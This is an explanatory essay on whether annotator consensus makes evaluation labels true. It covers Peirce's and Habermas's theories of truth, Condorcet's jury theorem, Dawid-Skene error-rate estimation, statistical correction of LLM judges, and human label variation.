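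In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth in terms of agreement. He held that we understand an idea when we know what practical effects its object would have. To call a body heavy, for example, means that it will fall if nothing holds it up. Real things affect thinkers only by causing beliefs, he argued, so to explain reality we have to explain how true beliefs differ from false ones. He looked to science for the difference. Investigators who measure the speed of light by different methods, such as observing the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, may disagree at first, but their results converge as each improves their method. Peirce concluded that truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate".

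Peirce had also defined the real as whatever is independent of what anyone thinks about it, and he saw that the two definitions appear to conflict. He answered that the final opinion doesn't depend on what any finite number of people think. The whole human race might accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the race lasted, and that wouldn't make the proposition true. If another species later investigated properly, it would reach the true opinion. Everyone alive can therefore be wrong under Peirce's theory, in the sense that they hold a belief that further investigation would overturn.

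Doctors made an error of this kind about stomach ulcers. For most of the twentieth century they believed that ulcers formed where gastric juice ate into a vulnerable stomach lining. In 1982, according to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005), the accepted major causes were stress and lifestyle. Evidence supported the emphasis on acid. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility and Greek Tragedy* reports that treatments to neutralise or suppress acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. But the ulcers often came back.

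Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, had noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples. He and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, looked for them in 100 patients. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005) reports that the two men found the bacteria in every patient with a duodenal ulcer, which forms just beyond the stomach, and in 80% of those with a gastric ulcer. The laboratory had been discarding its cultures after two days, and the bacteria grew only when staff left the plates in place over the Easter holiday of 1982. The Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected a summary of the early findings for its annual conference. The editor of *The Lancet* wanted to publish the full paper but had trouble finding reviewers who thought it important.

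Marshall swallowed about a billion of the bacteria, and ten days later a biopsy showed severe inflammation of his stomach. This was evidence that the bacteria could inflame a stomach, but not that they caused ulcers. Treatment studies gave stronger evidence that they did, because patients were cured only when the bacteria had been eliminated. The Nobel Assembly now attributes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers to the bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*.

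The bacterium Helicobacter pylori was causing ulcers before doctors accepted that it did, so we can say that the profession was wrong. If a developer had asked a panel of specialists in 1980 for the main cause of duodenal ulcers, they might have agreed almost perfectly, and the resulting answer key would have marked the correct answer as an error.

The ulcer case refutes the idea that experts' present agreement makes a claim true, but it doesn't refute Peirce, for whom the opinion of 1980 wasn't the final one. The problem with his definition is that it seems to reverse the order of explanation. Doctors came to agree that *H. pylori* causes ulcers because it does, but on Peirce's definition the truth of that claim consists in the fact that investigators would eventually agree on it. Peirce himself wrote in a manuscript that the conclusion investigators finally reach "depends entirely upon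 the observations". If so, the final agreement might be a perfect sign of the truth, but what the investigators observed makes the claim true.

Lost evidence is another difficulty. There is a fact about which entries in the mushroom dataset were of unknown edibility, but perhaps no investigation could now recover it. Peirce anticipated this objection, replying that nobody can tell what science might settle in a million years, which is more a hope than an argument. Atkins (2018), in *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion*, notes that Peirce later described truth as what people would believe if they could find the right method of inquiry. That version doesn't require anyone to complete the inquiry, but someone still has to say which method is right. If the right method is the one that leads to true beliefs, the definition is circular.

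### Habermas and ideal discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas applied the ideal to the conditions of discussion. In a 1973 essay, he wrote that the truth condition of a statement is the potential agreement of everyone else. *Truth, Knowledge and Reality* (Lafont, 1995) reconstructs his reasoning. To assert something is to claim that it is true. People question its truth only when somebody challenges the claim, and they then have to settle the matter by giving reasons, because experience alone can't settle it. Habermas concluded that a true statement is one whose assertion would survive this process and win a rational consensus.

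He did not mean any consensus that people happen to reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists four conditions that he came to regard as the most important for taking a discussion seriously as a test of a claim:

- Nobody who could make a relevant contribution has been excluded.
- All participants have an equal voice.
- They are free to give their honest opinion, without deceiving others or themselves.
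- Nothing in the process coerces them.

Real discussions rarely meet these conditions, and nobody can prove that one has. NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026) reports that critics have long complained that Habermas ignored imbalances of power. He could accept much of this, since the conditions also give people grounds for distrusting a manipulated consensus.

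Lafont's objection is more damaging. Knowledge is traditionally defined as true belief backed by good reasons. If a "justified" assertion must amount to knowledge, then "justified" already includes "true", and Habermas's theory is trivial. If the assertion only needs good reasons behind it, the theory is false, because people can have good reasons for a false belief. Specialists in 1980 could have discussed all their evidence openly and honestly and still overlooked the bacterium.

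A defender can make the conditions for agreement more ideal. Lafont quotes the American philosopher Donald Davidson's suspicion that this leads to a dilemma. Conditions that people could meet leave room for error, while conditions that exclude every error, perhaps by supplying all the evidence anyone could ever gather, have no useful connection with human abilities.

Habermas saw the difficulties early and never allowed the 1973 essay to appear in English. He later held that the objective world makes factual statements true, although people can describe and investigate it only through language. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) acknowledges that a statement may be false however well people have justified it.

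He kept the consensus theory for morality. He held that a moral norm is valid if everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the consequences of people generally following it. He wrote that rational agreement "merely points to" the truth of a factual statement but helps to make a norm valid. His reason was that relations among people depend on their intentions and practices in a way that the physical world doesn't.

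Whether a joke is offensive seems to fall between these. Suppose ten annotators, none of whom stammers, all label a joke that relies on a character's stammer "not offensive". Whether they could all be wrong depends on what the label means.

It may mean that people who stammer wouldn't be hurt by the joke. Then the annotators are predicting other people's feelings, and all ten can easily be mistaken. Peirce made a similar point about dreams. A dream exists only in someone's mind, but what that person dreamt doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about it.

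The label may instead mean that the joke is acceptable by the standards of a particular comedy club. Agreement among the club's regulars then comes close to making the label true, much as agreement among speakers settles what a word means. Habermas didn't expect values rooted in one group's history to win everyone's agreement.

The hardest reading is that the joke does no wrong to people who stammer. On Habermas's account, agreement would help to make this true, but only if the people the joke mocks took part freely. The ten annotators' agreement fails that condition. A whole society's agreement might fail it too, if people who stammer keep quiet for fear of more ridicule. A moral realist would say the joke could be wrong even if everyone accepted it after free discussion, while a relativist would deny any standard beyond what a society accepts. Clearer labelling instructions can get annotators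 to use the same meaning, but they can't resolve this ethical disagreement.

### Ideal agreement and a label made on one day

The main objection to defending consensus labels with these theories is that both tie truth to an agreement that nobody has reached. A label records what a few people chose on a particular day. Ueda (2020) observes in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth* that people justify their claims at a specific time and place, but truth isn't limited to either. So even if Peirce was right, two votes out of three don't make "supported" the true label.

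Ordinary labelling doesn't closely resemble Habermas's ideal discussion either. The developer decides who takes part. Each vote may count equally, but if the annotators work alone, the other two never hear the third annotator's objection, which might have changed their votes. Quality-control sets also give annotators a reason to guess the expected answer instead of giving their own.

The best reply is that we can learn about ideal agreement only through present agreement, because nobody can consult the final opinion of all inquirers. Someone who thinks today's consensus is mistaken has only today's evidence to go on, and can correct the consensus only by persuading other people.

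The American philosopher Richard Rorty defended a version of this view against Habermas. Cormick explains in *Habermas, Rorty y el problema de los interlocutores competentes* that Habermas held that whoever claims truth must be able to defend the claim "at any time and against anybody". Rorty agreed that we test beliefs by argument, but thought that a speaker need only aim to justify them to a competent audience. In *Truth and Justification*, his review of a later book by Habermas, Rorty (2003) writes that philosophers who follow John Dewey regard a standard of truth independent of every context as a relic of Plato.

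The reply is right about what people can reasonably do. A doctor in 1980 couldn't know what later research would show, and did well to prescribe a treatment that healed nine ulcers in ten. A developer who needs an answer key this month is in much the same position. But the reply concerns what people can find out, and the original claim was about what makes a judgement true. While Roxanne is driving, the petrol gauge may be her only way to tell how much petrol is in the tank, but the reading doesn't determine the amount.

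People can also find out what is true by means other than agreement. Marshall and Warren used biopsies, cultures and antibiotics to reach a conclusion that most of their profession disagreed with, and they were right. Rorty could answer that these results counted only once other doctors accepted them as reasons. That fairly describes how medical opinion changed, but agreement among doctors didn't determine which patients would relapse.

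Rorty's appeal to a competent audience also brings back the regress, since somebody has to decide who is competent. If the specialists of 1983 decide who is competent to judge a theory of ulcers, they may exclude the people who could correct them.

How much present agreement is worth therefore depends on the question. A large and varied sample of speakers comes close to settling what a word currently means, because the question is about their usage. For the joke, much depends on whether people who stammer were asked. A vote on the cause of an ulcer is worth only as much as the evidence the voters have seen and their skill in interpreting it, so adding a hundred more doctors trained from the same textbook may add very little.

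## The view that agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement may be good evidence that a label is true, even if it doesn't make the label true. When two doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, we have more reason to believe it than if only one had made it. We can use probability theory to work out how strong such evidence is and how to correct for the judges' mistakes, but the answers all depend on how often the judges are right.

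### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known result comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. He considered a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half. The voters are also right or wrong independently, so learning that one of them was right tells us nothing about the others. For an odd number of voters *n*, the majority is right with probability

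$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every *k* large enough to be a majority. The theorem is that $P_n$ rises and approaches 1 as the group grows.

If three annotators are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such annotators, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. A majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time even when each is right only 60% of the time.

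When each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse, and larger groups are less likely to reach the right answer. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time in a group of three and 31.7% in a group of five. Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the existing majority is one vote wide. The new voters correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. If each voter is right with probability *p*, the chances of these two outcomes are in the ratio (1 − *p*)*p*² to *p*(1 − *p*)², or *p* to 1 − *p*, so corrections are more common exactly when *p* is above one half.

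Forbidding voters to talk to each other isn't enough to make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that voters often have the same evidence, language and methods, and may sit in the same hot room. Anything that misleads one of them is then likely to mislead others. How much judges' mistakes overlap in practice is an empirical question.

A defender of the theorem can try to restore independence by considering one kind of item at a time. Among claims about announcements, for example, the remaining errors may come from each annotator's individual carelessness. But the theorem then requires annotators to be right more than half the time on every kind of item, including the misleading kinds. The encyclopedia describes this as a tension between independence and competence, because the two assumptions are rarely plausible together.

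Suppose four fifths of the claims in a set are ordinary and the rest are about announcements. If annotators are right 90% of the time on the ordinary claims and 40% of the time on the rest, each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall. But a majority of three is right 84.8% of the time, instead of the 89.6% that Condorcet's formula gives. A very large group would get almost every ordinary claim right and almost every claim about announcements wrong, so its majority would be right about 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator.

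The encyclopedia therefore denies that huge groups are infallible but defends the more modest view that larger groups do better. One way to support this view is to assume that voters' chance of being right is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. The example breaks this condition because it includes claims that voters have a 40% chance of judging correctly, but none with a 60% chance to balance them.

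### What one vote is worth

Condorcet's theorem describes how often majorities are right over many questions. A developer also wants to know how likely a particular label is to be correct. Suppose that three annotators independently label a claim, that each is right 80% of the time whichever label is correct, and that the two labels were equally likely before anyone voted. After a two-to-one vote for "supported", the dissenting vote cancels one of the others, so the probability that the claim is supported is 80%. After a unanimous vote, it is 98.5%. An answer key that stores only the winning label does not record this difference.

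The calculation changes if some annotators are better than others. Under the same assumptions, each vote multiplies the odds of the chosen label by *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the annotator is right. Suppose the two annotators who marked the claim about the 400 jobs as supported are each right 70% of the time, and the one who objected is right 95% of the time. The objection multiplies the odds that the claim is not supported by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, while the other two votes together multiply the odds that it is supported by (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4. The claim then has about a 78% probability of being unsupported, so majority vote picks the less likely label.

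To weight votes this way, the developer has to know how accurate each annotator is. The usual way to find out is to score annotators against an answer key, which is what the developer is trying to make.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to do without the key. Their subject was medical records, where observers may differ about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from the recorded answers alone. Applied to annotators, the method works as follows:

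1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate how often each annotator gives each answer to items of each true label. Estimate how common each label is too.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

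In step 3, let $\pi_k$ be the proportion of items whose true label is *k*, and let $\theta_j(k, l)$ be the probability that annotator *j* answers *l* when the true label is *k*. If $y_{ij}$ is the answer that annotator *j* gave to item *i*, the probability $q_i(k)$ that item *i* has the true label *k* is

$$q_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k, y_{ij})$$

Step 2 then estimates the rates from these probabilities:

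$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(k), \qquad \theta_j(k,l) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} q_i(k)}{\sum_i q_i(k)}$$

where *N* is the number of items. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities together is legitimate only if their answers are independent once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the model's key assumption.

Here is a small case. Annotators A, B and C label 200 claims, and all three agree on 94 of them. A is alone against the other two on 42 claims, B on another 42, and C on 22. In each group, half the majority votes are for "supported" and half for "not supported". Measured against majority vote, A and B are each right on 158 claims, or 79%, and C is right on 178, or 89%. The method then revises these figures:

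| Round | Accuracy of A and of B | Accuracy of C | Probability that C is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 89.0% | 36% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 88.0% | 46% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 88.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 72.7% | 88.8% | 53% |
| Final | 70.0% | 95.0% | 78% |

A and B often disagree with each other, while C usually agrees with at least one of them. The simplest explanation under the model is that A and B make many separate mistakes and C makes few. After enough rounds, the method therefore replaces the majority label with C's on the 22 claims where C disagreed with both. If the claim about the 400 jobs were one of those 22, it would be labeled "not supported".

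This improves on counting votes, and it shows that a record of who agreed with whom contains more information than a single kappa. Researchers now also apply it to language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for combining labels from several models that may each have a systematic bias.

The method also tends to estimate that an annotator makes a certain kind of mistake with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely believable. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) give this as one reason for adding assumptions about likely error rates before looking at the data.

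### The mirror solution

The votes alone don't determine the true labels or the error rates, because another solution fits the votes exactly as well as the final row of the table. In that solution, A and B are each right only 30% of the time, C is right 5% of the time, and the true label of every claim is the opposite of the one the method chose.

In the original solution, there are two ways that A and B can mark a claim "supported" while C marks it "not supported". The claim may be supported and only C is wrong, with probability ½ × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01225. Or it may be unsupported and A and B are both wrong, with probability ½ × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.04275. The sum is 0.055, or 11 claims in 200, which matches the data. The mirror solution swaps "supported" and "unsupported" in these two cases, so the sum is the same. The two solutions also give equal probabilities for every other pattern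 of votes, so collecting more votes would not help to choose between them. With five possible labels, there are 120 ways to assign the label names, and all of them fit equally well.

Researchers exclude the mirror solution by assuming that annotators are mostly right. Starting from majority vote makes this assumption implicitly. Pullin and colleagues make it explicit in their software's default settings, which express a weak belief that annotators do better than a coin flip, equivalent to about eight earlier answers of which 60% were correct. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts the calculation from error rates close to zero and describes this as a belief that most annotators are consistent. Strictly, the assumption has to be that they are correct, because someone who always swaps the two labels is perfectly consistent.

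Later mathematical work has not removed this ambiguity. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody in 1979 understood when the votes are enough to determine the error rates. Researchers have since proved that the votes are enough under certain conditions, such as when there are two labels, each annotator has a single error rate and everyone labels every item. But swapping the names of the labels always leaves the votes unchanged, so no proof about votes alone can show which name belongs to which group of items.

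Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, argues that the methods that grew out of Dawid and Skene's paper leave an infinite chain of validation, because their settings include expected error rates and somebody has to check that those rates apply to the people or models being tested. He prefers to check judges for logical consistency, which requires no answer key or such settings.

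He is right that the regress continues, but the assumption is much weaker than trusting an expert's whole answer key. A few clear cases are enough to reject the mirror solution. If everyone marks "The firm cut 400 jobs" as supported by an article that reports 400 dismissals, the mirror solution implies that the claim is almost certainly unsupported, which is not credible. A particularist, in Chisholm's sense, would accept such cases as a starting point.

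The harder problem is that annotators can beat chance overall and still do worse than chance on one kind of item. Plain cases don't reveal this. Some later models allow for differences between items. In one of them, called GLAD, the probability that annotator *m* labels item *i* correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_m \beta_i}}$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_i$ is the easiness of the item. If $\beta_i$ is zero, even an able annotator is only guessing. If it is negative, able annotators are usually wrong, as they might be about a misleading announcement. It would be useful to know which items are like that, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation* and related work leave it unclear whether votes can fix the values in models of this kind.

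### Correcting a machine judge with a small key

A developer with even a small answer key can do much better. Usually, a machine judge grades thousands of outputs, people grade a few hundred of those outputs, and the developer uses the comparison to correct the judge's overall result.

Suppose a model writes news summaries and the judge passes or fails each one. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good summaries that it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad summaries that it passes. If *t* is the true pass rate, the observed pass rate is TPR × *t* + FPR × (1 − *t*), because the judge passes some good summaries and some bad ones. Solving for *t* gives

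$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If the judge passes 80% of the summaries, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 40%, the true pass rate is (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 72.7%. The formula is useless if the two rates are equal, since the judge is then as likely to pass a bad summary as a good one. When the rates are close, dividing by the small difference magnifies every error in the other numbers.

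Both rates are calculated from the human key, so mistakes in the key affect the result. Suppose an expert marked 70 summaries in the key as bad and the judge passed 28 of them, which gives the false positive rate of 40%. A second expert then finds that 10 of those 28 were good and that the first expert had misread the articles. That leaves 60 bad summaries, of which the judge passed 18, or 30%. If the true positive rate stays at 95%, the corrected pass rate rises to 76.9%, and the model appears four points better although neither it nor the judge has changed.

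In that case the judge was right and the expert was wrong. If both make the same mistake, such as treating announced cuts as completed ones, the comparison shows no error, so the formula doesn't correct the inflated score.

Even a perfect answer key has to be large enough. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a set limit. The test counts failures instead of passes, but the algebra is the same. It tightens the limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which keeps the risk of certifying a bad model below a chosen level.

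Their formula shows how much this uncertainty matters. In one of their settings, a model's failure rate must be below 25%, the acceptable risk of wrongly certifying it is 5%, and there are 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from the judge. Suppose 25 of the 100 human-labeled answers are failures, and the judge appears to flag 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. If those rates were exact, a model that fails 25% of the time would be flagged 30% of the time. But they are estimates from a small sample, so the developer may certify the model only if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of its answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 18.8%. An ordinary test using only the 100 human labels would require a measured failure rate below about 17.9%, so the judge's 10,000 labels raise the limit by less than one percentage point.

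If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true failure rate of about 24.1% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap" and found that every practical method they tested fell short of the ideal.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the uncertainty by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a plausible range. They report an average squared error up to about 9% lower than comparable methods. A version that lets the judge's reliability vary with its confidence does up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative, and the gains are largest when human labels are scarce. However, the plausible range comes from the same human labels, so the method uses them more efficiently but doesn't check whether they are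 correct.

Because human labels are expensive, developers may be tempted to have a model supply some of the reference labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) examines judges of code quality using 54 collections of code. Human experts had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that for most of the test, its agreement figures measure agreement with that model, and calls this a real weakness.

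### How many human labels a judge can save

Another way to correct a judge avoids estimating its two error rates. The developer takes the judge's average score on a large set of answers, then adds the average difference between the human and machine scores on a small set that both have graded. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If $s$ is the human score of an answer and $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's score, the estimate is

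$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

where the judge alone grades *N* answers, and people and the judge both grade another *n*. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 summaries. On another 200, experts pass 73% and the judge passes 79%. The judge was six points too generous, so the estimate is 74%. If the small set is a random sample and its labels are correct, the estimate is right on average, whatever kinds of mistake the judge makes. A refined version relies less on the judge when its scores follow the human ones poorly. With the best choice of weight, it is never less precise than using the human labels alone.

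The attraction of this method is that a cheap judge might replace most of the expensive labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this hope fails in the case where developers need it most, when they test a new model that is better than the judge. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- Every answer gets a score of 0 or 1, both from the judge and from the ground truth.
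- The developer samples the answers independently and at random from one distribution, and doesn't select particular ones for human grading.
- The method of estimation is unbiased, meaning right on average, and doesn't model how the scores depend on the particular question.
- The judge agrees with the ground truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. If AG is the judge's agreement rate and *b* is the model's true score, then 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ *b*.

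Under these conditions, adding the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels, however many answers the judge grades. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500.

The proof uses the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's scores and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than $1/(1-\rho^2)$, and that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge is no better than the model.

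For example, suppose that a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and that the judge misgrades 100 of the 1,000. At best, the judge rejects all 100 bad answers and also 100 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Then $\rho^2$ is about 0.44, and 1,000 human labels with the judge's help are worth 1,800 without it. If the judge instead misgrades 10% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, the 1,000 labels are worth only about 1,640.

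High agreement does not guarantee even this much. A judge that passed 90% of answers at random would agree with the ground truth about this model 82% of the time. It would also give the correct pass rate on average, but it would save no human labels, because its verdicts carry no information about which answers are good.

An uncorrected judge can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and developers use its answers as the answer key. Model X gets those 80 right and 5 more, and Model Y gets the same 80 right and 10 more. Whenever X is wrong, the judge is wrong too, and they give the same answer because there are only two options. X therefore scores 95 against the judge's key, while Y, the better model, scores 90. Dorner and colleagues prove that the order always reverses when every model is right wherever the judge is right. They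 calculate that a developer who makes no assumptions about where the errors fall would need a judge with more than 99% agreement to rank models that differ by a couple of points.

They also measured how much human labeling a judge could save, using 2024 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they graded one model using another model's answers as the key. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies, they compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts. Adding a judge never helped more than doubling the number of human labels would have, except when a leading model graded a much weaker one, and on MMLU the savings were often much smaller. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

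The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models developers use. Its weak point is the assumption that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task. Checking a summary may be much easier than writing one, and a judge trained specifically to grade may be far more accurate than the model it grades. For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises from two to eight if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model. Choosing which answers to send to human graders could also help, although in their experiments it rarely brought the gain above a factor of two.

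The theorem also covers human judges, since the proof doesn't require the cheap scores to come from a machine. Dorner and colleagues apply it to crowdworkers, whom developers hire online to label items for small payments. If the workers' majority vote is less accurate than the model they are grading, their labels are worth little compared with correct ones. For example, a panel that usually mistakes announced job cuts for completed ones is of little use for measuring a model that usually tells them apart. The developer would do better to pay for a few hundred careful labels than for many thousands of ordinary votes.

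## The view that many questions have no single correct label

In 2020, a team from Google, Stanford and Amazon built the GoEmotions dataset by asking people to tag 58,000 Reddit comments with emotions from 28 categories. One comment read, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* lists the labels five annotators gave it. One chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and the fifth approval and desire. The team kept a label only if at least two annotators had chosen it, so the comment's only final label is "approval", which three of the five hadn't chosen.

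Kucharski then scored each annotator against the key using F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. On this comment alone, the annotator who chose approval and relief scores 0.67, because they found the one label in the key but added another, and the annotator who chose gratitude scores 0. Across the dataset, most annotators matched the consensus badly. A language model trained on the consensus labels scored 0.46, better than 87% of the annotators. Kucharski doubts that the model had learned much about human emotion in general. He thinks that, at best, it had learned the team's rule for combining answers. It did poorly on other emotion datasets until the team trained it further on each one.

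According to the view that many questions have no single correct label, disagreement like this is often information about the item or the people labeling it, and an answer key with one label per item discards that information. The GoEmotions comment supports this view only if the task was to record how readers take the comment. In that case, the five answers are the result, and "approval" summarizes them poorly. If annotators were trying to guess what the writer felt, they could be wrong, because the writer presumably felt something in particular.

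### Disagreement as a measurement

The computer scientists Aroyo and Welty (2015) gave an early defence of this view in *Truth Is a Lie*, drawing on medical texts they had paid online workers to annotate. The workers chose how two highlighted terms in a sentence were related, for example whether a drug treats a disease or causes it. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Another sentence said that when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, people used DDT to control the insects that carry typhus. Some workers chose "treats" for antibiotics and typhus, and others chose "prevents". A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since the shortage would otherwise be irrelevant, but the sentence doesn't state it. The amount of disagreement thus showed how clearly each sentence expressed a relation, and a developer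 could give unclear sentences less weight in training.

Their method keeps all the answers. Each worker's choice becomes a list of zeros and ones, with a one for every relation the worker selected, and adding the lists together gives a profile of the sentence. The same profiles help to identify careless workers. Suppose that 10 of 15 workers choose "treats" for a sentence and five choose "prevents". To score one worker, the method compares her list with the combined answers of the other 14, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. A worker who chose "treats" scores

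$$\frac{9}{\sqrt{9^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.87$$

while one who chose "prevents" scores about 0.37, and one who chose a relation that nobody else saw scores 0. The method leaves out the least clear sentences and averages each worker's scores over the rest. It marks workers as low quality only if they consistently disagree with the crowd and also rarely agree with any other individual worker.

Aroyo and Welty found that detailed instructions could raise agreement without improving the labels. Guidelines for a 2002 project told annotators to assume that geographical relations never change. A sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape the chaos in Washington therefore counted as placing her in Washington. Annotators who followed the rule would agree with each other but would have to give up the more natural reading.

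Experts didn't solve the problem either. Medical experts read that a physician had identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease, and they marked haemophilia as the cause because they already knew it was. This wasn't in the sentence, and crowd workers, who read more literally, didn't mark it. Across all the relations tested, the crowd was 81% accurate and the experts 79%.

Aroyo and Welty concluded from results like these that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement. Their evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. An accuracy of 81% requires correct answers to measure it against, and they criticize the experts for being wrong about what the sentence expressed. The typhus sentences support the narrower conclusion that some items have one correct label and others don't, and that a developer can't tell which is which from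 a single annotator's answer.

The linguist Barbara Plank gave the phenomenon its usual name, human label variation, in 2022. As Högberg and colleagues summarise her work, variation can come from inattention or lack of expertise. It can also come from an ambiguous concept, differences of opinion or culture, or a question with several correct answers. Plank argued that developers should keep the variation in the data, train models on it and use it in evaluation.

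This view conflicts with the statistical methods that estimate annotators' error rates without an answer key, because those methods assume that each item has one true label. Suppose 60 annotators find jokes about foreign accents harmless, and 40 who have such accents find them hurtful. A method that starts from majority vote will estimate that the 40 make many mistakes on these jokes, and more data would only reduce the uncertainty in that estimate.

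### Whose reading becomes the label

If annotators' backgrounds affect their answers, a majority vote favours whichever group supplies the most annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation published between 2020 and 2025, selected from nearly 31,000 at seven conferences. One finding in the review is that annotators are much more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. If one annotator in five belongs to the group that a comment attacks, the other four can outvote her every time, and the answer key will record the comment as acceptable with 80% agreement.

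The review also describes pressures that make annotators seem to agree more than they do. Annotators tend to guess the expected answer to protect their pay, and to accept any plausible label a model proposes when their job is only to confirm it. Munir and colleagues use the term "noisy sensor" fallacy for treating annotators as faulty instruments whose differences a developer should average away.

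In one experiment the reviewers describe, a system predicted how panels with different memberships would judge the same comments. Changing the panel's membership altered 14% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. This is better evidence than the review's general conclusions, which come from the reviewers' interpretation of themes across the papers. Their search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality" as well as neutral ones such as "ground truth", so critics of majority voting may be overrepresented. The review shows that the problem exists in many kinds of task, but it can't establish how often majority voting gives a harmful result.

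Högberg and colleagues extend the argument to measurements, where cultural background does not seem to matter. In one survey of Mars, a crater counted as "fresh" only if the researchers had one image of the site without the crater and a later image with it. A crater that formed last year at a site with no earlier image would not count, however new it looked. The researchers would have produced a different set of labels from a different archive of images.

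Högberg and colleagues discuss another Mars case, a model that classifies the planet's terrain to help plan a rover's landing. They report that the model was 74% accurate with 14 terrain types and 92% accurate when the same pixels were grouped into five broader types. They argue that neither set of labels is the right one until someone says what it is for.

The project's own paper, *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE* (Barrett, Balme and colleagues, 2020), reports both figures as average "intersection over union", a stricter measure than ordinary accuracy. For each type of terrain, it divides the area that both the model and the human labeller assigned to that type by the area that either of them assigned to it. Both figures come from the final run of the model, so the model doesn't seem to have become better at recognising anything. It had often confused similar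 surfaces, such as two grades of bedrock, and grouping them turned those errors into correct answers. Many of the surfaces also shade into each other, so any boundary between them is partly a matter of choice.

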